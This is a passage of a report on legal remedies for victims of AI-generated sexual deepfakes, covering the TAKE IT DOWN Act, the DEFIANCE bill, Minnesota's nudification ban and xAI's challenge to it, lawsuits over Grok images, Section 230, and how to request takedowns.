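The person depicted can sue without persuading a prosecutor to act, but her claims depend on where she lives. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, two Princeton researchers, note that 48 states had some law on image-based sexual abuse by 2023, but many of those laws date from before nudify apps and deal with real photographs. New York and California let people sue over sexually explicit fakes, as Molly Tranchin is doing under California's statute. Under New York's statute, a disclaimer is not a defense for the person who shared the image.

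A federal right to sue over intimate images has existed since 2022, but it is unsettled whether that right covers digitally altered pictures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*. The DEFIANCE Act, a bill that the Senate passed unanimously on 13 January 2026, would settle the question. It would let a depicted person sue anyone who knowingly made a sexual deepfake of her, shared it, requested and received it, or held it intending to share it, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026). The defendant must have known that she did not consent, or recklessly ignored the possibility.

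The difference between this bill and the two criminal laws is clearest when a man's possible actions are considered one at a time, assuming the person depicted is an adult.

| What he does with a sexual deepfake | Crime under the TAKE IT DOWN Act | Crime in England and Wales | Lawsuit under the DEFIANCE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes it and keeps it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Asks someone else to make it | No | Yes | Yes, if he receives it |
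| Threatens to share it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sends it to a group chat | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Posts it on a public site | Yes, if it meets the tests above | Yes | Yes |

Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. The lower figure is thirty times the NO FAKES Act's minimum against an individual. She would have ten years to sue from the day she discovered the image or turned 18, whichever came later, and could ask to use a pseudonym so that strangers wouldn't learn about the image from the lawsuit. The bill creates no liability for platforms, as the Riverfront Times' *The Senate Passed a Deepfake Bill in January* points out, which helps explain why it has met less opposition than the NO FAKES Act.

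The House has not voted on the Senate's bill, which was still at the House desk in late November and faces the same early-January deadline as the NO FAKES Act. Paris Hilton, who says that more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her are online, returned to the Capitol on 17 November to press for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026).

### When the offenders are schoolchildren

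In June 2026 more than a dozen parents and their daughters sued a Pennsylvania private school and several AI companies in federal court. They allege that the school "sat by" while male students generated hundreds of sexual deepfakes of at least 59 girls, Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students* reports. The number of girls matches the case at Lancaster Country Day School, where prosecutors charged two boys in juvenile court in December 2024, more than a year after the school received a tip.

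Suing the school makes sense when boys made the images, because even a $150,000 judgment is worth little against a teenager with no money. Federal prosecutors are unlikely to help either, because federal law generally leaves offenders under 18 to state juvenile courts, which aim at rehabilitation and often hold closed hearings. Elliston Berry was 14 when a schoolmate made a fake nude of her, and her testimony helped persuade Congress to pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Greeno (2025) reports that the student victimized nine girls at their Texas high school. The Act's criminal offence would therefore probably not have led to a federal prosecution in her case.

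Proving who made a deepfake is also difficult. Schoolchildren pass pictures on quickly, and the boy who posted one may not have made it. Investigators in the Brooklyn cases apparently used account records, IP addresses and social media activity, according to Tech Newsday's *FBI arrests two men in major crackdown on AI deepfake porn* (2026), and Beck reports that the FBI matched one man's driving records to a profile picture. That evidence ties a person to an upload, but investigators need the phone or the nudify app's records to show who generated the image.

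Police can get a warrant for those, but a family usually has to file a lawsuit before it can demand them. The Pennsylvania families have not named the AI companies they are suing, which suggests they don't yet know which tools the boys used. Their claim against the school avoids much of this problem because it depends on what the school knew and when, and they may not have to prove which boy made which picture.

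Delay hurts both criminal and civil cases. While a school decides whether to call the police, students can delete images, replace phones and keep generating more. Parents who learn of a deepfake would do well to report it themselves and immediately record the account names, dates and links. Copying the pictures is risky, because a sexual image of a child can be illegal to possess, even for the child's family.

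### Whether the Act deterred anyone

A criminal law can also deter people who are never prosecuted. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) looked for that effect in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*. The House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April 2025, which made it almost certain to become law. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed after a service provider dropped it. The study treats the two events as one shock and examines what happened elsewhere.

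The researchers counted weekly posts on three forums from 1 November 2024 to 30 September 2025. On two, they also counted newly active contributors, meaning people who had not posted for two months. They collected no pictures. They withheld the names of two forums: Site A, which has a section reserved for deepfakes, and Site B, where users tag their own uploads. The third is a large anonymous message board with a section where people request sexual images.

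To estimate what would have happened without the shock, they used a method called synthetic control. For each deepfake section, they found the weighted average of the forum's other pornographic sections that best matched that section's activity before 28 April. They used this average as the expected level for the following 23 weeks. The estimated effect is the gap between the expected level and the real count.

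A gap could still be due to chance, so the researchers repeated the calculation for each ordinary section as if the Act had targeted it. They then ranked all the sections by how much worse the prediction became after April. If the deepfake section ranks first out of 27, the probability that it did so by chance is 1 in 27, or 0.037.

| Forum and measure | Average weekly gap from expected level | Rank | p-value |
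|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfake posts | +737.1 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Site A, newly active deepfake contributors | +111.2 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Site B, posts tagged "AI-generated" | +102.7 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Site B, newly active "AI-generated" contributors | +11.1 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Site B, posts tagged "Fakes" | +17.0 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Site B, posts tagged "Celebrities" | −64.8 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
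| Message board, posts in the requests section | +3,294.2 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

Five of the seven measures rose clearly above the expected level, and the other two showed no significant change. Site A's increase is large compared with its deepfake section's average of about 1,570 posts a week over the whole period. The message board's result is weaker than it looks, because the lowest possible p-value with only ten sections to rank was 0.100, and because the board was offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the shock.

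The researchers also read the text of 1,000 opening posts from the requests section, and 86.1% asked for a sexual deepfake. Most of these requests seemed to concern private people, whom the posters described as girlfriends, wives, co-workers and classmates. The Act is meant to protect these people, but requests for pictures of them continued.

Users moving from MrDeepfakes presumably account for some of the growth, but probably not all of it. Site A's weekly excess of 111 newly active contributors adds up to about 2,560 over 23 weeks, while only 1,880 people ever posted media on MrDeepfakes. The comparison is rough, because someone who returns after a long break counts as new again and former viewers may have started to post.

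The study's conclusion that the shock moved activity around without suppressing it is reasonable for these forums, but its claims that the Act "caused" increases are too strong. Site A began to diverge from its expected level in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. The researchers suggest that users anticipated the Act or reacted to a British online-safety deadline on 16 March. A simpler possibility is that AI image tools were improving quickly in 2025, which would have increased activity in the deepfake sections but not in the ordinary pornography used for comparison. Synthetic control cannot separate that trend from the effect of a law. Site B's "AI-generated" tag was also fairly new, and it covers invented people as well as real ones.

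The design also cannot separate the effect of the Act from that of the closure of MrDeepfakes, which might have pushed posters to other forums even if Congress had done nothing. The absence of a fall is more useful because it suggests that news of a coming federal crime did not deter people. But it reflects only the reaction to an announcement, since the data end in September 2025, before anyone had been convicted under the Act and almost eight months before platforms had to start removing images.

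## Taking action against the maker of the tool

Thousands of people may use one nudify app, so stopping its maker can do more than prosecuting any single user. In February 2026, three women told a Minnesota House committee that one man, a trusted friend, had used AI to make sexual images of all three. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, said he had also made such images of more than 80 others. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which summarises the hearings, also cites evidence that more than half of victims do not know who targeted them.

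Even if a victim identifies the person who made the images, that person may be a schoolboy with no money, or may not have broken the TAKE IT DOWN Act because he never shared them. A toolmaker usually has an income, and a court can order it to change its service.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota was the first American state to ban nudification tools outright, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*. The bill, HF 1606, passed with one vote against it. The governor signed it on 7 May 2026 and it took effect on 1 August, but a federal appeals court put it on hold two months later.

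The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* defines "nudify" as altering or generating a picture so that it shows an intimate part that the original picture of an identifiable person did not show. The result must also be realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to the person pictured.

This law bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users nudify pictures with it, or from nudifying pictures for them. It also bars anyone from advertising such a service. The user who uploads the photograph is not liable. The law exempts software that requires a user's "technical skill", meaning a substantial amount of human skill and judgment, so companies that sell ordinary photo-retouching software are exempt.

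Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act and the NO FAKES bill, a toolmaker's liability depends on what the tool is mainly for. HF 1606 has no such test, so it covers a general editor like Grok as well as a site that advertises undressing. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, tested 155 face-swap apps that accept any two pictures and found that 70% had no technical safeguard against putting a face on a nude body. None of the apps they studied described itself as a nudification app, so a law aimed at tools that exist for undressing people would miss nearly all of them.

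HF 1606 also differs from the TAKE IT DOWN Act. In each example below, someone posts a picture of a real adult woman on a public site.

| Picture | Crime to publish it under the TAKE IT DOWN Act | Toolmaker liable under HF 1606 |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic nude by an automatic tool, without her consent | Yes, if it harms her or the poster meant it to | Yes |
| Realistic picture of her in a bikini by an automatic tool, without her consent | No | Yes, on the state's reading |
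| Realistic nude by an automatic tool, made and posted at her own request | No | Yes |
| Realistic nude that a skilled retoucher made by hand, without her consent | Yes, if it harms her or the poster meant it to | No |
| Obvious cartoon | No | No |

The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. At the maximum, 1,500 edits by users in Minnesota could cost a company $750 million. Any penalties go to services for crime victims.

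Under HF 1606, the depicted person can sue the toolmaker for up to three times her actual losses, including mental anguish, plus punitive damages, legal fees and an order to stop. If she proved $20,000 in lost wages and distress, a court could award up to $60,000 before any punitive damages. Unlike California's publicity statute, HF 1606 sets no minimum award, so someone who cannot prove much loss may get little.

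### xAI's objections and the state's answers

xAI, the company behind Grok and now part of SpaceX, sued Minnesota's attorney general on 27 July 2026. It argues that the ban violates the First Amendment. The outcome depends partly on which test the courts apply. A law that restricts speech because of its content has to pass strict scrutiny, which means that the state must have a compelling reason and must choose the least restrictive way to act on it. A law that regulates conduct, or applies regardless of content, needs only a substantial reason and must not burden much more speech than necessary. xAI accepts that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping fake nudes of people who have not agreed to them. It objects to how much else the ban covers.

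The clearest problem with HF 1606 is that it does not mention consent. The ban therefore covers images that the depicted person agreed to or even made, as xAI points out in the lawsuit that Fortune (2026) describes. The state answers that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one, and that the ban only stops her from using a dangerous tool to make it.

That answer is weak, because the state's reason for the ban is the injury to someone who did not choose to appear nude, and nobody is injured here. The state's better argument is that an app cannot easily tell whether the person uploading a photograph is the person in it, and a consent exception might let every nudify site protect itself with a tick-box. Some of the sites Gibson and colleagues studied already had such a box.

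A second problem is the list of body parts. According to Masnick and Moody in *Nudification stories*, a collection of posts from the technology blog Techdirt, Minnesota's legislators took the definition of "intimate part" from the state's law on criminal sexual conduct, which includes the groin, the buttocks, the breast and the inner thigh. The list makes sense for deciding which kinds of touching are crimes, but ordinary beach photographs show most of these parts. The legal commentator Kathryn Tewson, quoted in the posts, pointed out that Grok would break the law if she asked it to change her own sundress into a bikini.

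The state does not deny that the ban can cover images of people in swimwear. Its lawyers distinguish a swimmer who chooses to appear in swimming trunks from a fully dressed man whom software puts into them. This reading would protect the women whom Grok users put in bikinis, but it would also make many more harmless edits illegal.

xAI raises further objections. The ban has no exceptions for art, medicine, journalism or politics. It applies to pictures that nobody shares. A company is liable even if it did not know about an edit and had tried to prevent it. On satire, the state says that parody is exempt because viewers can tell it isn't real, and that anyone who wants a shirtless politician can make one by hand. The first point fails for satire that looks realistic and is obvious only from its context. The second concedes that the ban restricts some lawful satire.

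In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a state law against sharing real intimate images and upheld it. Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) argues that the law survived because the legislature had drafted it narrowly, with clear exemptions. The law applied only to private images that someone shared intentionally and without the depicted person's consent. HF 1606 has none of these limits.

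The state mainly replies that HF 1606 regulates a product, so the case law on speech hardly applies. On this view, xAI is not speaking when it offers an image editor. The speech comes from its users, whose rights xAI cannot defend because it forbids them to nudify people. Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that xAI has even begun suing some users who allegedly did so.

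The state also says other laws are not enough because they work only after someone has made the image, and often only if the victim finds it and can identify who made it. In its complaint, xAI reported that in 2026 it had suspended 50,000 accounts and sent more than 70,000 reports to the national clearinghouse for child abuse images. The attorney general's lawyers cite these numbers as proof that existing laws have not stopped the abuse. They compare the case with *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), in which the Supreme Court recognised that suing the distributor may be the only practical option when huge numbers of people misuse one product.

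xAI has challenged the whole law, which is harder than challenging one use of it. To win that way, it has to show that the ban's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. The state says that most nudified images are made without consent, and xAI has not counted the lawful edits that the ban would stop. That comparison is the state's best chance. If the courts think mainly of fake nudes, the ban may survive, but swimwear and bare thighs would add many ordinary pictures to the other side. A version limited to nudity and lack of consent would be much easier to defend.

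### The ruling on delay, and the appeal

Judge Donovan Frank ruled against xAI on 4 September 2026 without deciding any of this. xAI wanted a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law while the case continued, and had to show that it would suffer irreparable harm without one. It had sued almost three months after the governor signed the law and had asked for emergency relief only three days before the law took effect. The judge wrote that the delay "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). He also held that the public interest clearly favoured the state. On 9 September he refused to suspend the law during xAI's appeal (Miller, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, 2026).

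The judge had some precedent for this. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, refused to block the state's law on election deepfakes because a legislator had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). But according to the Techdirt posts, three months is a normal time to prepare a constitutional case, and xAI sued before the law took effect.

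The state's lawyers fairly reply that xAI sued late and forced a rushed decision. Opponents of a Minnesota ban on prediction markets, due to take effect on the same day, sued at once, and the judge in that case had time for full arguments before August. But xAI's delay is a weak reason to leave a possibly unconstitutional law in force for the length of a lawsuit, especially when the law's penalties reach $500,000 for each use.

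On 2 October, the Eighth Circuit suspended enforcement of Minnesota's AI nudification ban. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Appeals judges normally consider who is likely to win before granting such an order, so the order is a bad sign for the state, but not a ruling on free speech.

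The pause may protect only xAI and bind only the attorney general. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 31 July records that xAI asked Judge Frank to bar enforcement "against xAI", and the attorney general is the only defendant. The law also lets individuals sue, so a woman in Minnesota could still try suing a nudify site. The site would raise the First Amendment as a defence, and her case would depend on the same unsettled questions.

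### San Francisco, Meta and the regulators

Governments can also act against the makers of these tools without a special statute. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify sites that had drawn about 200 million visits in six months. He used California's unfair-competition law, which lets public lawyers sue a business for practices that break other laws, in this case laws on sexual deepfakes and child abuse images.

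By June 2025, ten of the sites were offline or no longer available in California. One operator, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 and accept a permanent ban on running such sites. That is a good result for a lawsuit by one city, but a site that blocks users in California can still make fake nude images of Californians if someone in another state uploads their pictures.

California's legislature has since made such cases easier. In January 2026, its statute on sexual deepfakes also began to cover people who knowingly or recklessly help make or share them. A company can also be liable if it keeps supplying a deepfake pornography service after a prosecutor has sent it evidence of what the service does.

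In June 2025 Meta sued Joy Timeline HK, the maker of the nudify app CrushAI, in Hong Kong to stop it from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said the company had repeatedly evaded its ad review. If Meta wins, the app will lose a source of customers, but it may stay online, and the people shown in its fake nude images will receive nothing.

Larger regulators stepped in over the pictures that Grok made in the winter of 2025–26. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026 under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into xAI two days later and then sent the company a cease-and-desist letter. On 26 January the European Commission began formal proceedings against X under the EU's Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6% of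 turnover. In February, Britain's data-protection regulator began investigating both X and xAI.

In their cases, Ofcom and the Commission treat X as a platform that did too little about illegal content. That approach suits Grok's replies in public threads, but not images that a tool makes privately for one user. Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate images made in Grok's separate app, because the Online Safety Act does not cover every kind of chatbot. By then, the British government had promised to make it an offence to supply tools designed to make fake nudes.

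In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member governments agreed to amend the AI Act to ban AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. Under the agreement, a maker also breaks the rule by releasing a general-purpose tool without reasonable safeguards, even if the tool wasn't designed to undress people. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and the Act's fines for banned practices run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Anyone planning a complaint should check the final wording and start date in the EU's *Official Journal*.

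The agreed ban includes a consent test and protection for companies that take reasonable precautions, both of which xAI says Minnesota's law lacks. American legislators who want a ban that survives in court could copy both. The drawback is that every case would involve a dispute about whether the company's precautions were reasonable.

### Lawsuits by the people depicted

On 18 November 2026 Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI and X in federal court in northern California. She had posted a photograph of herself in a fur coat and hijab. Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), which summarises her complaint, reports her allegation that several accounts asked Grok for sexual versions of the photograph and that Grok posted them in reply. Some allegedly showed her in bikinis and lingerie, and one removed her hijab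 along with her clothes. She alleges that when she reported the pictures in January, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else, and that some were still public in March.

None of her seven claims is a right of publicity claim. The first is for intentionally distributing sexual images without consent, under California's deepfake statute. Three are product-liability or negligence claims about how the companies designed and marketed Grok. The other three are for negligent undertaking (failing to take care in a task one has taken on), negligently causing emotional distress, and intentionally causing emotional distress.

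It makes sense that the plaintiff left out a likeness claim, because section 3344 requires commercial use and makes the losing side pay the winner's legal fees. The deepfake statute doesn't require commercial use, and it allows damages of $1,500 to $50,000 per violation, or up to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. But it covers only nudity and sexual conduct, so the bikini pictures probably fall outside it. The negligence and design claims don't have that limit, and she may need them for most of the images.

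Al-Khatahtbeh also says that she never opened an account with xAI or accepted its terms. This matters because when Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Elon Musk, sued xAI in New York in January 2026 over Grok images, the company sued her in Texas and argued that its terms required her to bring her case there. Al-Khatahtbeh did have an account on X, whose terms also specify Texas courts, so X may try to move at least part of her lawsuit.

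A separate class action in the same California court concerns children. *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (Huo, 2026) reports that new plaintiffs joined it in July 2026, and that they say people used tools from xAI and Stability AI to make sexually explicit images of them as children. The amended complaint has five plaintiffs. Federal law lets victims of child sexual abuse material sue for their losses or a fixed $150,000, even if their likeness has no market value. But it generally requires a knowing violation, and a company whose software produced an image automatically will deny that anyone there knew about it.

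Of the two defendants, xAI runs Grok on its own computers, so it can check requests, keep records and block accounts. Stability AI has released versions of its Stable Diffusion model that anyone can download and run on their own computers, where the company can't see how they are used. It may argue that the person who ran the model, or an app maker who adapted it, caused the harm. The plaintiffs' best answer would concern what Stability AI did before release, including what it left in the training data.

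Two Arkansas families and a British member of parliament have also sued over images generated by Grok. SpaceX has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims, according to the Minnesota attorney general's memorandum.

### Whether the image is the company's own content

Anyone who sues the maker of such a tool in the United States can expect a defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. That section prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided, so a woman usually cannot sue a social network for hosting a fake that a user uploaded. The open question is whether a user who types a request into an image generator has "provided" the resulting picture.

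The statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it, so a company loses the protection if it helped to create the picture, even if the user helped too. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a company helps in this sense if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The flat-sharing website was responsible for the answers about sex and sexual orientation that it made users choose from a menu, but not for what they wrote in an open comment box.

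Under that test a nudify app has little defence. The user supplies a photograph of a clothed woman, and the app adds the nude body, which is the unlawful part. Grok is a harder case, because the user comes up with the abusive idea and types it in. xAI could argue that Grok is a neutral tool that carries out instructions, like the comment box. Al-Khatahtbeh answers in her complaint that "a user prompt is a request for material; it is not the material itself."

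She has the better argument, because the person who asked for the picture did not draw any of it, and Grok posted the result on X from its own account. Her design claims give her a second route around Section 230. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed parents whose sons had died in a car crash to sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, because the claim was about the product and not about anything a user had published.

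Minnesota's arguments could make its own law harder to use. The state says xAI has no free-speech interest because users create the images. If that is true, xAI can reply that the images are information provided by someone else, and HF 1606 expressly preserves Section 230 protection. The state cannot easily argue both that users alone create the images and that xAI is responsible for creating them. Al-Khatahtbeh says instead that Grok creates the images. If she is right, Section 230 does not protect xAI, but the company has a stronger claim that the images are its own speech. A court could still hold xAI responsible on that basis, since the First Amendment does not protect every kind of speech.

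### Publicity claims and Section 230

Section 230 does not limit "any law pertaining to intellectual property", and the right of publicity is often considered intellectual property. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether this exception covers state laws.

In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the publisher of an adult magazine sued companies that provided web hosting and payment services to sites with stolen pictures of its models. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230's exception for intellectual property claims covers only federal intellectual property. It reasoned that Congress wanted one national rule and that state laws on likeness vary too much to provide one. A publicity claim in California therefore fails if the court decides that users provided the images.

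The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, took the opposite view in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). Karen Hepp, a television newsreader in Philadelphia, found a security-camera picture of her in online advertisements, including one for a dating service on Facebook. The judges held, two to one, that Section 230's exception for intellectual property law includes state law, and that Pennsylvania's publicity statute qualifies because it protects the commercial value of a person's identity, so her claim against Facebook could continue.

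*Hepp* follows the statute's wording more closely, since "any law" does not naturally mean "any federal law". But it helps famous people more than private ones, because Pennsylvania's statute requires a likeness with commercial value. The decision also affects where to sue. A performer with a publicity claim against a California company can be sure of jurisdiction in California, but *CCBill* applies there. The law on Section 230 is better for her in Philadelphia, but she has to show that the company aimed its conduct at Pennsylvania.

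The split over the intellectual-property exception matters only if users provided the images. A plaintiff who proves that the company's software created the picture doesn't need the exception.

### Makers abroad

All of these claims are much easier to bring against xAI than against an anonymous company overseas. In October 2025 a New Jersey teenager sued the operator of Clothoff in federal court because boys at her school had used the app on her photographs when she was 14. Her lawyers, who believe that people in Belarus run the company, were still trying to deliver the court papers in January 2026.

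If a defendant does not respond, the court can enter a default judgment. This may still help, because an American web host or payment company may drop a customer after seeing a court order. But collecting damages requires finding assets or persuading a foreign court to enforce the judgment. Meta avoided this difficulty by suing CrushAI's maker where it was registered, which a large company can realistically do but a family rarely can.

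HF 1606 is meant to help by letting courts hear any case in which the plaintiff lives in Minnesota, but a state cannot extend its courts' power beyond the constitutional limit. That limit defeated the Illinois suit against the maker of Voila AI Artist. A nudify site that takes payment from customers in Minnesota is easier to sue there than one that merely allows visitors from the state. The woman in the photograph may not know whether the classmate paid, and would need the site's records to find out.

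## Getting an image taken down

A person depicted in a nudified picture can often get it removed faster by asking the companies that host it than by suing the anonymous nudify site. A lawsuit can take months just to reach the site's operator, and the picture may stay online all that time. Since 19 May 2026, American law has given many hosting companies 48 hours to comply with a removal request. The depicted person doesn't need a lawyer or proof of who made the picture, but she has to send a request to every service that holds a copy.

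### Saving evidence and finding each copy

RAINN's *How To Report & Remove Non-Consensual Intimate Images (NCII) Online*, a guide from an American nonprofit that supports victims of sexual violence, recommends saving evidence before reporting an image. For each copy online, the depicted person can note the web address, account name, date and time, and take a screenshot. If the image shows anyone under 18, the person saving evidence should write down the details without copying the image, because of the legal risk.

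A person who wants an image taken down should report it and save the evidence before blocking anyone or deleting anything. *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Li, Kennon and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 13 people in the United States whose intimate images others had made or shared without consent. One had blocked and unblocked a man who was threatening to post her nude photos, and Reddit then would not let her report him. She had also deleted Discord messages that she found hard to look at, so she no longer had the evidence she needed for a report there.

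Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026) warn in *Mapping the Burden* that repeatedly searching for copies of a picture can push it higher in search results and recommendations, and that an abusive partner with spyware on the victim's phone may see the searches. A trusted friend can search from another device.

The next step is to find out who hosts each copy. A link in a chat may lead to a file on another site, and a search result links to a page hosted by someone else. If a site has no reporting form, a public lookup of its domain name usually shows the registrar and sometimes the web host, and both may accept abuse complaints.

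A fake image shared in a group chat is harder to get taken down if the person it depicts isn't in the group, because they can't see the message. A group member can report it in the app, or tell the person the group's name, who sent the image and when. If the chat is end-to-end encrypted, the company can't read it and probably has to rely on a member's report.

### Choosing the ground for a request

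| Ground | Who can send it | Pictures it reaches | Time limit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | The depicted person, or someone she authorises | Nude or sexual pictures, real or fake | 48 hours | Leaves out swimwear and underwear |
| The platform's own rules | Usually anyone | Whatever the rules ban | None | The platform can refuse |
| Copyright | The copyright owner or an agent | Copies of a picture she owns | Prompt removal, with no set number of hours | The uploader may receive her name and address |

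The U.S. Congress put the 48-hour duty in the same Act that made publishing sexual deepfakes a crime. The duty applies to public websites and apps that mainly carry what their users post, including messages, videos and games. It also applies to sites that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images, whoever supplies them. Email services, internet access providers and services that mainly offer material they choose themselves, such as news sites, are generally exempt. Harlan and colleagues count Google Search as covered, but a court might disagree because a search engine mostly points to other people's pages.

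A valid request has four parts, which the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) sets out:

1. the signature of the depicted person or someone she has authorised, which can be electronic
2. enough information for the platform to find the picture
3. a brief statement that she believes in good faith that it is nonconsensual
4. her contact details

For the third part she could write, "This is a fake nude picture of me. I did not agree to its publication." The Act does not require a police report or an identity document. If the platform receives a valid request at 9 p.m. on Friday, it has until 9 p.m. on Sunday to remove the image.

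The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies". Orrick notes that the law leaves the meaning of "reasonable" uncertain. A cropped version may not count as identical, so it is safer for the person requesting removal to list the address of every copy they know about.

The duty covers only what the Act counts as intimate, so bikini pictures aren't covered. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* found that 60.4% of the conversations in which Grok made sexual deepfakes involved more revealing clothing or poses, while 42.2% involved removing clothes or increasing nudity. The categories overlap, but many of the pictures probably don't qualify. For those, the person shown has to rely on the platform's own rules, which are sometimes broader. Google, for example, accepts requests about fakes that show a person in "an intimate state".

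### Copyright notices

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) protects platforms from copyright liability if they promptly remove infringing material after the copyright owner sends a notice. Before 2026, this was the only legal way many depicted people could press a platform to remove an image, but it depends on owning the copyright, which usually belongs to whoever took the photograph.

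Copyright normally belongs to the photographer, not the person in the picture. If a classmate put a woman's own selfie through a nudify app, and the fake keeps her face and the background, she can plausibly argue that it copies her work. If a friend or a school photographer took the picture, she needs the copyright owner to send the DMCA takedown notice. She doesn't own the generated image either. American copyright requires a human author, so the parts that the software made may belong to nobody, or to the classmate if he added enough to count as an author. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) criticises the DMCA because Congress designed it for copyright holders, not for the people in the pictures.

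Even a woman who owns the copyright in a photograph may prefer to seek its removal without a copyright notice. X passes the full name, street address and email address of anyone who sends such a notice to the person who posted the picture, which is dangerous if he is a stalker. He can also send a counter-notice, after which the platform may restore the picture within about two weeks unless she sues.

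A controlled test in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that copyright notices worked quickly on X in 2024. The researchers generated nude pictures of five women who do not exist, and used face-recognition and reverse-image searches to check that the pictures resembled nobody real. Ten new accounts each posted all five pictures. The researchers reported 25 of the 50 posts as nonconsensual nudity and the other 25 as copyright infringement, in similar words, and watched them for three weeks.

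X removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group within 25 hours, taking 20.3 hours on average, and temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them. It removed none of the 25 pictures in the nudity group, did not respond to the reports about them, and took no action against the accounts that had posted them.

Low viewership probably doesn't explain why X left some posts up, because the posts averaged only eight views and the ones it removed had similarly few. The lack of an official ID is a more plausible explanation, since X's nudity form listed one among its requirements and the invented women had none. But X never asked for the missing ID, although it did ask for more information when the researchers tested a copyright notice that was too short. In another test, X removed a reported picture but left up a duplicate posted by the same account.

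The test covered only X, and it predates the federal duty, so it doesn't show how X handles a TAKE IT DOWN request today. It does explain why campaigners wanted a removal law with penalties.

### Sending the request and checking the result

Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes the forms on 16 services. X has an option for the Act under "Private or non consensual content", while Bluesky puts deepfakes under "Adult content". A web search for the platform's name may show ads for paid removal services above the official form, which is free.

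Paying for help can leave victims worse off. In October 2026 a federal court temporarily halted a firm that sold help against sextortion, meaning threats to release intimate images unless the victim pays. The FTC (2026) accuses the firm of misleading customers into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks.

The depicted person should keep a copy of her request and any confirmation number. Friends can send reports too, and several of the people Li and colleagues interviewed organised this, but a friend's report triggers the 48-hour deadline only if she has authorised it. After 48 hours she should check the image's web address from a browser that isn't logged in, because Harlan and colleagues found that platforms sometimes hide a reported picture only from the person who reported it. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh alleges that X did this to her.

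If the picture is still up, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) directs her to the agency's complaint site. A complaint may help the FTC build a case but won't necessarily get the picture removed, and the Act does not let her sue the platform for missing the deadline.

### Search engines

A search engine can drop a page from its results, which makes the picture harder to find but leaves it online. This helps most when the site hosting the picture ignores removal requests. Google's policy sets three conditions: the picture shows the person nude, in a sexual act or in an intimate state; the person did not consent to the picture or to its publication; and nobody is currently paying the person for it. The person pictured has to ask each search engine separately.

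Links removed from Google's search results may not stay gone. One person Li and colleagues interviewed got links removed, but the sites uploaded the pictures again, sometimes within a day. That person filled in Google's removal form four to six times, roughly every two or three days.

### Registering a hash

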